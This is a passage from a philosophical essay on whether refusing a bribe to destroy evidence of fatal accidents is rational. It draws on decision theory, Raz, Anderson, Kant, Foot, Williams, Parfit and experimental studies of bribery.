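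Others propose ignoring chances that are small enough. The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach combines this with lexical utilities, so that an engineer with an absolute principle could still shred the old files if they were unlikely enough to contain evidence. But whether a chance is small enough to ignore depends on how we divide it up, a problem that Barrington (2022) discusses as "partition sensitivity" in *Deontological decision theory*. A 10% chance that an archive contains evidence becomes a thousand 0.01% chances if we consider its files one by one, and each of those looks negligible.

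Martin Smith proposes ignoring outcomes because they would be abnormal, not because they are improbable. It would be abnormal for an ordinary clear-out to destroy the only evidence of a crime, so the engineer may disregard that possibility. But if the briber puts the record in one of a million identical envelopes, has her draw one at random, and pays her to shred it, drawing the record would be no more abnormal than drawing any other envelope. She apparently could not disregard that chance, although it is no greater than the chance with the old files. Smith's solution reflects the fact that the briber set up the draw to hide a crime, which the probabilities leave out, but it also means refusing a fortune over a one-in-a-million chance.

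### If money runs out of value

The argument from risk assumed that the billionth dollar is worth as much to the engineer as the first. Hardly anyone values money that way. If we drop the assumption, she can refuse every sum and still obey all four axioms.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolute principles in this way, using ordinary expected utility theory. The trick is to put a ceiling on the total value of the less important good and to make the wrong worse than the ceiling. For example, let the utility of B dollars to the engineer be

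u(B) = 100 × B / (B + 1,000,000)

which rises towards 100 but never reaches it, and let knowingly or unknowingly hiding a crime cost her 1,000. Leaving the penalties aside, she will run a risk of concealment only if it is smaller than u(B) divided by 1,000.

| Payment | Utility of the payment | Greatest chance of concealment she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| $1,000,000 | 50 | 5% |
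| $9,000,000 | 90 | 9% |
| $999,000,000 | 99.9 | 9.99% |
| Any sum | Below 100 | Below 10% |

This engineer takes the weekend's work because a one-in-a-million risk is far below 0.01%. She refuses any sum to destroy a record she knows is evidence. She also needs no special rule for envelopes. Once the first few payments have made her rich, further ones are worth so little to her that the risks she accepts can never total more than 10%, however many envelopes the briber brings.

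The approach runs into trouble when the benefits go to different people. Smith objects that if we cap the badness of headaches so that no number of them outweighs a death, we have to count one person's headache for less than another's. This objection doesn't apply to the claim that the engineer's second million matters less to her than her first. But a briber could offer to spend the money on saving children's lives. To refuse however many he promised to save, she would have to treat the thousandth child as worth less than the first, which is much harder to defend. She might reasonably refuse any sum for herself and still be unsure whether to refuse that offer.

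### What is not for sale

All these calculations treat the engineer's objection as a very large quantity. She may think that it is not a quantity at all.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz calls two options *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Improving one option slightly can show whether they are equal. If keeping the record and taking $100,000 were equal in value, an extra $1,000 would make taking the money better. If she still cannot rank them with the extra $1,000, they were not equal.

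Raz argues that friendship and money are like this, and that refusing to exchange one for the other is part of being a friend. He does not mean that friendship is worth more than any sum. Somebody who sold a friend for a high price would show that she did not understand what a friend is, rather than that she had miscalculated the friend's value. Yet a person can take a better job in another city, knowing that some friendships will fade, without selling her friends. Likewise, the engineer could accept a slight risk of losing evidence in the course of ordinary work and still regard the truth about these deaths as something she will not exchange for money.

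Treating the options as incommensurable gives up completeness, the axiom that a person can compare any two options, rather than continuity. The argument from risk no longer applies, because there is no *m* to calculate. But incommensurability alone doesn't explain why she should refuse, since reason would seem to permit both options if neither is better. The explanation comes from Raz's further claim that some relationships and roles depend on not making certain exchanges. Her critic could ask whether keeping inspection records is such a role.

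In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that goods differ in *how* we should value them as well as how much. We use a tool, respect a stranger and love a friend, and on her view an act is rational if it adequately expresses the attitudes that its objects deserve. The engineer therefore has reason to refuse the bribe, because accepting it would treat the families' claim to the truth as a commodity that belonged to her. A larger offer would not change this, and shredding expired files does not treat their claim that way.

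Anderson's account fits the way people talk about bribes better than assigning any large value to refusal does. It has trouble with the briber who offers to save children. Refusing him may express a wrong attitude too, towards the children, and we would need to know whether refusing or accepting was worse.

Another of Raz's ideas explains why the size of the bribe might not matter. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he distinguishes ordinary reasons, which we weigh against each other, from *exclusionary* reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. His example is Ann, who has to decide late at night whether to make an investment. It may be a very good one, but she is tired and does not trust her judgment, so she declines without assessing its merits.

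The engineer might treat payments from interested parties in the same way when she decides what happens to a record. A million dollars would then make no more difference than a hundred, because she leaves both out of her deliberation, and nothing needs to have infinite weight. An exclusionary reason can also be limited in scope. Hers might exclude personal gain but not a threat to somebody's life, so no sum of money would move her, although other things could. She still has to give her critic a reason for excluding the money. Ann's reason was that she was in no condition to judge.

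### Distrusting a tempting calculation

An engineer is in a worse position to judge when offered $100,000 than when tired, because the offer rewards reaching one particular answer. In *Ethical Injunctions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) defends rules that people should keep even when their own reasoning tells them to make an exception. He thinks someone who concludes that it would be right to rob a bank for the greater good is more likely to have corrupted judgment than to be correct. He also thinks history shows that some kinds of act, such as deceiving oneself, are "black-swan bets", which usually seem to turn out well but occasionally cause a disaster the person had not imagined.

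The companion essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* gives an evolutionary reason for the distrust. People may sincerely believe they are seeking power for everyone's good, and then use it for their own benefit. The belief comes easily because ancestors who acted on it benefited.

Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with people who think a wrong act would be best for others, whereas the critic says only that taking the bribe would be best for the engineer. But a tempted engineer would probably also look for reasons why taking it would be best for others. She might tell herself that the families would be happier not knowing, or that the accident would have happened anyway.

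Yudkowsky argues that she cannot solve the problem by allowing for her bias and redoing the calculation, because the corrected calculation comes from the same untrustworthy source. He advises people to ask whether they are cleverer than their ethics before they are really tempted. He also observes that people who revise their principles because they have thought of something new nearly always make them more lenient, which we would not expect if they were only correcting mistakes.

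How much this supports the engineer depends on which part of the calculation she distrusts. If she distrusts her estimate of the chance of exposure, her case for refusing gets weaker as the offer rises. At $100,000, accepting stops being profitable on average if the true risk is 20% instead of 10%, and a tempted person could easily misjudge the risk by that much. At $1,000,000 the true risk would have to be above 71%, and at $10,000,000 above 96%. If she distrusts her judgment of how bad the concealment is, a larger offer gives her more reason to distrust it, because she will be more eager to believe the wrong is small.

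This defence does not need an infinite *m*. She could accept that some sum would justify concealment and still refuse to look for it while somebody is offering her money. The defence also allows her to shred old files, since nobody is tempting her when she does. Yudkowsky is unsure whether he can endorse rules that hold whatever a person believes, and he regards "the end does not justify the means" as consequentialist reasoning applied one level up. In the case as described, her evidence supports the 10% estimate, so she cannot refuse on the ground that it must be wrong. Yudkowsky similarly calls it a dodge to escape a thought experiment by denying that a human being could know what it stipulates.

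### What people do when the offer rises

People who say they would never do something at any price may be mistaken about themselves. In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people say they would not trade for anything else, such as the survival of a species. People who held such values often said the amount of damage made no difference, and became angry at the thought of a trade.

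Baron and Sarah Leshner then tested how firm these statements were, in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). People were more willing to make exceptions after trying to think of counterexamples. They also accepted trade-offs when the probability and size of the harm were small compared with the benefit. Many stated absolutes therefore seem to be strong rules that people announce without thinking of the exceptions. This is roughly what the argument from risk predicts, but while it shows that many people who claim to have no price have one, it doesn't show that everyone must.

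Social pressure is one reason people might overstate their principles. Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), described a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. Participants thought less of an administrator who chose the boy after long reflection than of one who chose him at once. When the choice was between two boys, they preferred the administrator who took his time. By this standard, hesitating over the bribe would make the engineer look worse, and someone who wants to be thought honest has a motive to say that no sum would tempt her. What people say they would refuse may therefore differ from what they do when the money is real.

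In *Bribery*, Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2019) had two participants compete for a prize by writing jokes, while a third, the referee, picked the winner. The competitors could send the referee a bribe. When referees could keep only the winner's bribe, the money distorted their decisions. When they could keep both bribes whatever they decided, they chose the better joke 84% of the time, often in favour of the person who had paid less. An experiment in an Indian market gave similar results.

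The comparison separates the effect of gratitude from that of greed. Referees who kept both bribes had as much reason as the first group to feel obliged to the higher bidder, but nothing to gain by favouring him. Most of them behaved honestly once they could do so without losing money. The engineer is like the first group, because she keeps the money only if she does what the briber wants.

To compare bribe-taking in games and at work, Olivier Armantier and Amadou Boly (2013) had people mark exam papers, one of which came with money and a request to find few mistakes. Some did this in a laboratory and others in what they took to be an ordinary job. *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis, 2026) reports that in the studies in Burkina Faso and Canada, changes in the conditions affected behaviour in much the same way in both settings. That supports using games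 to find out what makes corruption more or less common, but it does not establish that the same proportion of people would refuse a bribe in a game as at work.

Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis's own experiment gave people repeated chances to refuse. They divided 396 participants into 99 groups, each with three "citizens" and one "judge", and each group played 12 to 15 rounds. In every round, the citizens chose how much to pay into a common fund, and each could offer the judge up to five points. The judge saw everyone's contributions and offers, accepted or rejected each offer, and could then pay to punish any of the citizens. Rejected offers went back to the citizens, so a judge who refused an offer gave up the points offered.

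Judges who rejected a larger share of offers tended to describe corruption in their country as less widespread, though the estimate was imprecise and came mostly from the contrast between judges who never refused and those who sometimes did. Perhaps people who take bribes prefer to think that everyone does, or perhaps judges learned from the game how readily people take them. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the experiment.

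Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis also describe an experiment by Levati and Nardi (2023) in which third parties harmed by the corruption could communicate with the players. Citizens then offered fewer bribes, but officials were not significantly less likely to accept those they were offered. If the same held in the engineer's case, a letter from the families might discourage the briber more than it strengthened her resolve.

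Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026), in *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, came closest to measuring something like *m*. They scanned the brains of 32 people who reported die rolls and could earn €2 to €8 more by lying. People lied in 55.3% of trials at first, and in 69.6% while they were also predicting the choices of a group that mostly cheated. With an honest group, they lied in 60% of trials, which was not significantly different from the starting rate. The researchers fitted a model in which each person weighs the extra money against a moral cost. In the version that fitted best, other people's cheating temporarily made lying more attractive without changing the person's own underlying preferences. An engineer in a firm where everyone sells records might therefore find the bribe harder to refuse, even if she minded the concealment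 as much as ever.

None of these games involved hiding a crime. Misjudging a joke or misreporting a die roll does not keep anybody from learning how a relative died, so people may well have refused less often than they would in her position. The sums were also far too small to test an absolute refusal. Benistant and colleagues had to leave three people out of their models because they had either always lied or always told the truth in the opening trials. Someone who always tells the truth when a lie would earn at most €8 has shown only that their moral cost is above €8, and they might lie for €9 or for no sum at all.

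## Reasons that hold whatever one wants

Nearly every defence of the engineer so far has relied on something she cares about, such as the truth about the deaths or her own part in hiding it. Suppose another engineer, who wants only money and expects to feel no guilt, accepts the same offer. He meets the standards of taking suitable means to his end, maximising his expected utility and improving his expected material payoff. But if people have some reasons regardless of what they want, he may have ignored one, and his acceptance, rather than her refusal, may be irrational.

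### The prince's order

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagines a man who claims that he cannot resist his lust when he has the opportunity. Kant thinks the man would obviously resist if he were going to be hanged outside the house immediately afterward. Kant then supposes that the man's prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false testimony against an honest man whom the prince wants to destroy. The man may not dare to claim that he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could. Kant thinks the man knows he can refuse because he knows he ought to.

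The story suggests that people can do what they believe they ought to do even when they will die for it, but it does not show that lying for the prince would be irrational. A follower of Hume could say that a man who refuses cares more about the honest man than about staying alive, and that a man who cares less has no reason to refuse.

Later in the book, Kant suggests telling a ten-year-old about an honest man whom others press to help slander an innocent and powerless person, such as Anne Boleyn when Henry VIII accused her. They offer him gifts and high rank, and he refuses. Then his friends desert him, his relatives threaten to disinherit him, a prince threatens his life, and his own family begs him to give in. Kant expects the child to approve when the man refuses the gifts, and to revere him by the end. The engineer has refused only a bribe, which matches the first and easiest part of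 the story. Kant says virtue here is "worth so much only because it costs so much". If he is right, philosophers who defend honesty by showing that it benefits the honest person leave out what makes the refusal admirable.

### Whether everyone could sell their records

Kant judges an act by its *maxim*, the principle on which the person acts. His categorical imperative is to act only on maxims that could hold as laws for everyone, and it applies whatever a person's goals are.

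Kant's example in the *Critique* is a man whose maxim is to increase his fortune by every safe means. The man is holding a deposit for somebody who has died and left no record of it. Kant says the maxim would destroy itself as a law, because if everyone were allowed to deny a deposit that nobody can prove, people would stop leaving deposits.

We can apply the same test to the engineer who accepts the bribe:

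1. His maxim is to destroy a record in his care whenever someone pays him enough and he is unlikely to be caught.
2. Suppose that everyone who keeps records acts on this maxim, and that everyone knows it.
3. A file with nothing incriminating in it would then prove nothing, because investigators would assume that the keeper had sold the rest.
4. The briber is paying for a file that looks innocent. If no file could look innocent, he would have no reason to pay.
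5. So the engineer can make money from his maxim only if most other people do not act on it.

This follows an interpretation Christine Korsgaard defended in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985). She argued that a maxim fails the test if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everybody used it for that purpose.

The test does not depend on whether other people would copy the engineer, or on what he would lose if they did. So his maxim would still fail if he were about to retire far from any machine, whereas the moral cost in Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's model would then be close to zero.

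The argument has weak points. A court needs evidence to convict, so a missing record might still help the briber even if everybody suspected that it had been destroyed. The test also seems to rule out harmless maxims, such as driving to work at six to avoid the traffic, which would not work if everybody did it. The result also depends on how we word the maxim. "Destroy a record when I am the only person who has been offered money" might pass. Kantians reply that the test applies to the maxim a person really acts on, and the engineer would take the money whether or not anyone else had received an offer.

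Another version of Kant's principle, from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), avoids some of these problems. It requires us never to treat people merely as means, but always also as ends. However we describe the engineer's maxim, the bereaved families cannot agree to the concealment, because it works only if they do not know about it.

### The premise that critics deny

Even if Kant's test picked out every wrong act correctly, the argument would still need the premise that it is *irrational* to act on a maxim that could not be a law for everyone. Critics deny this premise more often than any other part of the argument. A pickpocket knows that he depends on most people carrying their own money. He may be unfair, but his plan does not seem inconsistent, since he never proposed that everyone should live by theft.

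Kant did not try to derive the premise from something more basic. He said that awareness of the moral law forces itself on us as a "fact of reason", and that we cannot deduce it from earlier truths, such as our freedom. His evidence was how ordinary people judge. If an acquaintance justified his false testimony by claiming a sacred duty to look after his own happiness, then listed what he had gained and how carefully he had avoided discovery, we would laugh at him or recoil. A man who has won money by cheating at cards may think himself prudent, but if he compares his conduct with the moral law he has to say, "I am a worthless fellow, though I have filled my purse."

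Kant infers that the cheat must be judging himself by some standard other than his own happiness. That seems right, but it shows only that people have two standards, not that falling short of the moral one is irrational.

Korsgaard tried to supply the missing argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). According to Wallace and Kiesewetter, Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard do not think of practical reason as discovering independent facts about what to do. They think its principles bind us because they are part of what it is to be a rational agent. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

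1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. To answer, they need some conception of themselves, such as being a parent or an engineer, that makes certain acts worth doing.
3. Any one of these identities may be optional, but a person who had none would have no reasons at all.
4. People need them because they are human, which here means being a creature that has to have reasons in order to act. So anyone who thinks that anything is worth doing must value their own humanity.
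5. Reasons are public. If my humanity gives me reasons, it also gives you reasons, and yours gives me reasons.

The engineer who accepts the bribe thinks the money is worth having. By this argument, he is committed to valuing his own humanity, and therefore also the humanity of the families he deceives.

The last step of Korsgaard's argument, from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's, is the hardest to accept. An egoist will say that his humanity gives reasons only to him, and other people's humanity gives reasons only to them. Korsgaard replies by comparing reasons to words, which could not have a meaning that only one person was able to understand. But even if other people can always understand my reasons, it does not follow that they must share them.

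David Enoch raised a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if valuing humanity is part of being an agent, the engineer could ask why he should be an agent instead of a "shmagent", who does most of the same things without that commitment. Defenders answer that he has no such option, since even asking the question is something an agent does. Enoch doubts that this helps, because a person who could not stop playing chess might still have no reason to try to win.

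### Villainy without inconsistency

Philippa Foot's *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971) attacks Kant's premise by comparing morality with etiquette. A hypothetical imperative stops applying to a person who drops the end it serves, but Foot points out that not every "should" works this way. If a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room, the secretary need not withdraw the remark after learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and would enjoy the scandal, because the rule applies to him whatever he wants.

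Nobody infers that the member has a reason to obey. Foot presents this as a dilemma for anyone who thinks that every moral "should" gives a reason. Either people can create reasons by making up silly rules and stating them without conditions, or a "should" that applies regardless of what a person wants does not always give a reason. If it does not, we need to know why a moral "should" always does.

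In a better-known paper of 1972, *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, Foot concluded that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, 2018). So the engineer who accepts the bribe is dishonest and unjust even if he does not care. But a man who ignores etiquette is likewise rude, whether or not he cares. Hauptli (2013), in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, quotes her explanation of why morality seems to bind us more tightly. Someone can feel that she *has* to do what morality demands without believing that anything compels her, just as she can feel as if she is falling without believing that she is moving downwards.

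Foot did not think this undermined people like the engineer who refuses. Kant assumed that anyone not acting from duty was pursuing his own pleasure, which Foot considered a mistake about human beings. Someone may care about the common good and want to live openly with her neighbours, and therefore reject dishonesty even when nobody would discover it. Foot compares such people to volunteers. The citizens who endured the siege of Leningrad during the Second World War were, as far as she knew, not troubled that their loyalty to the city depended on what they happened to care about.

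One objection to the comparison with etiquette is that moral reasons may not depend on rules. Without the rule about the smoking room, the member would have no reason to keep ladies out, but if we abolished every rule about inspection records, people would still have died, and their families would still not know why. Perhaps the deaths are the reason for keeping the record, and the moral rule only draws our attention to them. Foot always held that facts about human life determine what morality requires, so she could accept much of this. But in 1972 she would have added that the deaths give a reason only to someone who cares about them or about justice.

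She did not apply the same test to self-interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she still believed that people have reason to look after their own interests, whatever their desires. This is a problem for her, because someone indifferent to his own old age could use her argument about etiquette to deny that he has reason to save for it. If his indifference does not cancel his reason to save, we need to explain why the engineer's indifference cancels his reason to tell the truth.

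### Owen Wingrave and the army

Bernard Williams gave a more general argument that also covers prudence. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), he holds that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from what already motivates him. He counts loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and ways of judging things as motivations, along with desires. Deliberating can mean working out how to combine several aims, or imagining an outcome so vividly that one stops wanting it. Motives that rest on false beliefs do not count.

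Williams calls reasons of this sort "internal", and asks whether there could be "external" ones that have no connection with a person's motives. His example comes from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insists that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family would say that there is a reason for him to join anyway. Williams argues against them as follows:

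1. If something is a reason for acting, it must be possible for somebody to act for that reason.
2. The family tradition cannot move Owen unless he comes to believe that it is a reason to join.
3. If he came to believe this, he would gain a new motive. The family needs him to gain it by thinking correctly, and not because a rousing speech carried him away.
4. Correct thinking has to start from some motive he already has. But if it could lead him from there to the army, he had an internal reason to join all along.
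5. So the claim that he has an external reason is false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

Williams thinks we can still tell the engineer who accepts that he is selfish or cruel, or that things would be much better if he cared about the families. But if nothing in him would respond to their claim, we cannot accuse him of being irrational. Williams calls that accusation "bluff". He adds that the trouble with an egoist is not typically irrationality. He also holds that it is not irrational, in any sense in which the question is intelligible, to have motives of fairness that go beyond self-interest. So his view also gives us no grounds to call the engineer who refuses irrational for acting on such motives.

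The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Korsgaard replied that this step assumes reasoning can produce a motive only from another motive, which Kant denied. If Kant is right, anyone who can reason can already respond to the moral law, and that capacity is among his motivations. Williams thinks his opponents have to prove that reasoning can produce a motive without starting from one. The argument is also hard to interpret. In *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009), Stephen Finlay finds weaknesses in four versions commonly attributed to Williams, and thinks that readers have widely misunderstood him.

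### An accepter who feels no guilt

Kant points out, in an argument much like Butler's, that only someone who is already at least half honest feels remorse. Warning the engineer that he will regret taking the money therefore works only if he already accepts that he should refuse it.

Guilt aside, whether the man has a reason to refuse may depend on what he would do if he thought harder. Perhaps he has never pictured the families and would return the money after an hour with them, or perhaps nothing he could learn or imagine would make any difference to him.

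| Does this person have a reason to refuse? | The engineer who refuses | An accepter whom meeting the families would move | An accepter whom nothing would move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foot in 1972 | Yes | No, unless he already cares at some level | No |
| Williams | Yes | Yes, if the change would come from sound deliberation | No |

The middle column is the hardest to fill in. Williams admits that there is no fixed boundary between reasoning and conversion, so it may be unclear whether the man had a reason all along or has become a different person. He regards this vagueness as a merit. He adds that we are seldom entitled to assume that nothing in a person would respond to reasoning, which may explain why it seems natural to tell a wrongdoer that he has a reason to stop.

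The real disagreement is over the right-hand column. If the man has no reason to refuse, then the worse someone's character is, the fewer reasons he has to behave well. Foot and Williams can say that this looks alarming only because we assume that if he has no reason to refuse, accepting the bribe isn't wrong. Kant would say that the man still has a reason to refuse even if he ignores it.

### Letting the good act judge the theory

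Foot changed her mind. In *Rationality and Goodness* (2004), she discusses a letter that a farm boy from the Sudetenland wrote to his parents on 3 February 1944. The Nazis had condemned him and a friend to death for refusing to join the SS. He wrote that both of them would rather die than have the deeds of the SS on their consciences. Foot asks whether their choice was rational.

She thinks neither of the two usual theories can show that the boy's refusal to join the SS was rational. If rationality means satisfying one's present desires, we would have to suppose that he no longer wanted to live or no longer feared hanging, which is unrealistic, or call a choice rational merely because someone made it. If it means serving one's own long-term good, we could point to the remorse he would have felt in the SS, but it would be special pleading to claim that remorse always outweighs an early death.

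Foot's solution comes from her friend Warren Quinn, who examined how practical rationality and moral virtue might conflict in *Rationality and the Human Good*. Philosophers had usually started with a theory of rationality and then tried to fit moral action into it. Quinn reversed the order:

1. We think of practical rationality as a kind of master virtue, whose verdict on what to do has special authority.
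2. A theory that considers only how well people satisfy their desires, or serve their own good, will sometimes permit or even require disgraceful acts.
3. If rationality could require disgraceful acts, it would be hard to see why it should have that authority.
4. So a theory with this result has misdescribed practical rationality.

On this view, we can call the engineer's refusal rational without first showing that it would satisfy her desires or make her happier. If a theory implies that she was irrational and that the man who took the money did well, that is a reason to reject the theory. Foot notes that we already reason this way about foolishness. When someone risks her whole future for a trivial whim, we call it foolish first and adjust our theory to fit. Parfit used the same method when he judged it irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

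A defender of the thin notion can reject the first premise. He can say that rationality is only skill in getting what one wants, that the engineer who accepts the bribe has plenty of it, and that it has no special authority over how we should live. This position is consistent, but a critic who adopts it can no longer expect to embarrass the engineer who refuses by calling her irrational. She can agree that she lacks this skill and reply that it is not always worth using.

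Even with Quinn's reversal, other reasons can sometimes override a moral consideration, such as the fact that someone made a promise or that a statement would be a lie. Foot calls it a confusion to think that moral considerations always take priority. A soldier in enemy hands may lie to save himself, and an unexpected chance to fulfil a lifelong wish may justify breaking a trivial promise. So her later view does not generally support an absolute refusal. It supports the engineer because, all things considered, hiding the cause of people's deaths for money is shameful, and $100,000 is not the sort of consideration that could change that.

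Foot explained why some acts count as shameful using the account of human goodness she developed in *Natural Goodness* (2001). On this account, we judge an oak or a wolf by what members of its species need to live well in their characteristic way. Human beings live by acting on reasons, and they need to be able to trust one another. A person whom the deaths do not move at all is therefore defective in his will, much as a blighted plant is defective in its leaves. She did not mean that virtue helps people survive or reproduce. Choosing not to have children is no defect, and justice may require someone to give up his life.

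Some philosophers, including Tim Lewens, doubt that modern biology has any place for such standards. Others, including Jennifer Lockhart and Micah Lott in 2024, argue that biologists already rely on them when they identify something as alive. Even if the biology is sound, the engineer who took the money may ask why he should mind being a defective human being. Foot thinks this question is misplaced, because if responding to justice is part of practical rationality, then asking for a reason to do it is asking for a reason to act on reasons.

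### Rational but wrong

Derek Parfit agreed with Kant that people have reasons that do not depend on what they want, but he did not conclude that wrongdoers are irrational. In *On What Matters* (2011), he treats what people have reason to do and whether they are rational as separate questions, as Broome does. On his view, a person usually acts rationally when her beliefs would give her enough reason for the act if they were true. So a clerk who shredded the inspection record because the briber had convinced him it was a spare copy would have acted rationally, even though the facts gave him a strong reason not to.

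The engineer who takes the bribe has no such excuse, because he knows what the record is. On Parfit's account, accepting is rational, although wrong, if the facts as the engineer sees them, including the money, the risk and the deaths, give him enough reason to accept. If they don't, he is failing to respond to a decisive reason that he is aware of. Even then, Parfit would hesitate to call the engineer irrational, because he reserves that word for failures that we might also call senseless or crazy. Destroying evidence for $100,000 is neither, so "wicked" may be the better word.

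This view makes it easier to say what is wrong with the man, because we don't need to find a hidden inconsistency in him. It also makes it much less plausible that the engineer who refuses is irrational. She knows that people have died, that the record shows why, and that someone wants to pay her to hide it. If these facts would give anyone good reason to refuse, she has responded to them correctly.

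### Whether there is a final verdict

Suppose morality requires the engineer to refuse the bribe and self-interest requires her to accept it. Someone who asks what she ought to do *overall* wants a verdict that takes both into account.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), Henry Sidgwick looked for a rational way to settle conflicts between duty and self-interest and failed to find one. It seemed evident to him that each person has reason to pursue her own good, and just as evident that one person's good matters no more than another's from an impartial point of view. He could reconcile these principles only if duty and self-interest always coincided, and he saw no way to prove that they did without assuming that God, or some moral order in the universe, rewards the good. Otherwise, reason could not settle a real conflict between them, and the stronger non-rational impulse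 would determine what the person did. If Sidgwick is right, neither the engineer who refuses the bribe nor the man who accepts it is irrational.

Wallace and Kiesewetter mention a way of reducing the conflict. Sidgwick thought our duty is to promote everyone's good impartially, which can demand enormous sacrifices. Other philosophers think morality gives people some freedom to favour their own lives. Such a morality would let the engineer spend her savings on a house instead of giving them to strangers. But it would hardly let her sell evidence, so the bribe would still create a conflict.

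Parfit thought that Sidgwick was partly right. When one act would be better for the person who chooses and another would be impartially better, he held that she often has sufficient reason to do either, but not always. For example, nobody could rationally save himself from a minute of discomfort instead of saving a million people from death or agony. We can weigh our own good against other people's only roughly, so either choice is rational in a wide range of cases. Beyond that range, on either side, only one choice is rational. If the bribe falls within the range, both engineers choose rationally. Otherwise, the average gain of $50,000 is too small to justify hiding how people died, and only refusing is rational.

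David Copp and Evan Tiffany deny that there is anything for such a verdict to be about. In *The Ring of Gyges: Overridingness and the Unity of Reason* (1997), Copp asks us to suppose that one standard settled every conflict between morality and self-interest. It would have to be more important than either of them, but by what standard? If by its own, that proves nothing, since morality and self-interest are each supreme by their own standards too. If by some further standard, then that one is supreme, and we have to ask the same question about it.

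On this view, which Tiffany develops in *Deflationary Normative Pluralism* (2007), the engineer morally ought to refuse and prudentially ought to accept, and no further "ought" decides between the two. Foot made a similar complaint about the sentence "One ought to be moral". She said that it is trivial if the "ought" is a moral one, and that she had never found anyone who could explain an "ought" that is "free floating and unsubscripted". So a colleague could call the refusal irrational by some standard, but could not add that this standard is the one that really counts.

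Ruth Chang objects that we do seem to settle such conflicts. Suppose someone lets a child drown to keps his shoes dry. He plainly did what he ought not to have done, and it would be odd to say only that he did badly by the standard of morality and well by the standard of self-interest. Or suppose someone loses a leg because she crossed a collapsing bridge to return a library book on the day she had promised. Her reason to keep her leg was plainly stronger than her reason to be punctual. In *All Things Considered* (2004), Chang argues that such judgments depend on a more comprehensive value that includes both considerations, even if we have no name for it. If these easy comparisons make sense, the hard ones probably do too.

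A pluralist can reply that people are able to choose without any further "ought". Most of us care far more about a child's life than about shoes, and our confidence may reflect nothing more. This reply seems less convincing as a description of someone who is still deciding. An engineer who thought about the bribe for a week would be trying to get the answer right, not to find out which of her motives was stronger, and she might worry that her strongest motive was misleading her.

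If Chang is right, there is a correct verdict on the bribe, but her argument does not establish what it is. To show that refusing is irrational overall, someone would have to show that an average gain of $50,000 outweighs the reasons against hiding how people died, just as keeping a leg outweighs returning a library book on time.
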